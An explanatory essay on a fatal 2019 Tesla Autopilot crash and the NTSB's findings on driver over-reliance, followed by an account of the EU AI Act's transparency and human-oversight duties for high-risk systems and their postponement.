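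Accident investigations give far more detail about a single failure than usage records do. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 struck the trailer of a lorry crossing a road in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020), the car was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h), and neither the driver nor Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, braked or tried to avoid the trailer.

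The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that over-reliance on automation had made the car's driver inattentive. It also criticised Tesla for a design that let the driver stop paying attention and for failing to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, which this road did not meet. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) notes that the five-mile stretch had about 34 junctions and private driveways where vehicles could join the traffic. At 69 mph, a car would pass one roughly every eight seconds.

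Warning a user about failure involves a prediction, a message and a response, and the crash tested all three. The prediction was good for the type of road, since Tesla had designed Autopilot for certain conditions that this road did not meet. There was no useful prediction of the specific event, since Autopilot took no action to avoid the trailer.

Tesla had also told drivers to pay attention. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB found that Autopilot's design let drivers go for long periods without steering or watching the road, which was inconsistent with Tesla's warnings (Fortune, 2017).

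The clearest failure was that the driver, despite the warning, did not watch the road closely enough to see the lorry and brake. Experience may have made the warning seem irrelevant, because vehicles rarely pull out at the worst moment and someone could pass thousands of junctions with Autopilot on without seeing anything go wrong. Drivers in the cruise control simulator likewise tended to forget problems they had read about but never experienced.

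One crash cannot show how often drivers ignore such warnings. Investigators study journeys that end badly, not those on which a driver remembers the limits and takes over. The NTSB's chairman said this was the third fatal crash the agency had investigated in which over-reliance on Autopilot and Autopilot's design had both played a part, so it was not an isolated event. But it is impossible to calculate a rate from three crashes without knowing how many drivers used Autopilot on similar roads and what they would have done in an ordinary car.

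The NTSB's criticism points to a remedy that relies less on the driver. A car could use its location to prevent Autopilot from being switched on where there is cross traffic. This is a form of deferral, based on the same prediction as the written warning, but it works even if the driver has forgotten the manual. It also causes some disuse, because the driver loses Autopilot's help on journeys when no vehicle would have pulled out.

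### What the EU AI Act requires

European law combines duties to inform people about failures with duties to let them intervene. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes these duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or as safety components of medical devices. Under the Act, a *provider* develops a system or has it developed, and a *deployer* uses it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what the provider's instructions for deployers must contain, including:

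- the accuracy the provider found in testing and that deployers can expect, with the measure used
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- any known or foreseeable circumstances in which intended use, or misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people
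- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret its output and use it appropriately.

These items amount to an overall accuracy figure and a description of weak spots. Article 13 does not require a confidence score or a warning for each output, although a provider might choose to supply one to help deployers interpret results. The instructions also go to the deployer, which may be a hospital or bank, so the doctor or loan officer who sees the output may never read them.

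According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

The article also requires them to be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in legislation. One practical difficulty is that the article gives no test of success. A provider could show that it had told every user about automation bias even if those users still accepted every wrong answer.

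The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This check is required whether or not anyone doubts the match. It also doubles the checking work, which may be why the Act does not require it for all high-risk systems.

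None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance as reasons the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

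Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same regulation also weakened a duty on staff training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

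The evidence so far suggests that disclosure alone will not achieve the purpose of the two articles. Telling people an AI's overall accuracy barely improved their decisions about strangers' incomes, and a standard disclaimer did not change how medical students used ChatGPT. In Delray Beach, a driver died while using a driving system on a road outside the manufacturer's own design limits. A provider could disclose all the accuracy figures and risks in Article 13, and people could still use its system outside its limits.

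Article 14 leaves room for stronger measures. It requires oversight that matches the system's risks, with safeguards built into the system where technically feasible. In a driver-assistance system under similar rules, such a safeguard could prevent the system from operating on unsuitable roads. In software that ranks job applicants, it could require recruiters to record a judgement before seeing the ranking. How far providers will have to go beyond written instructions depends largely on technical standards that are overdue.
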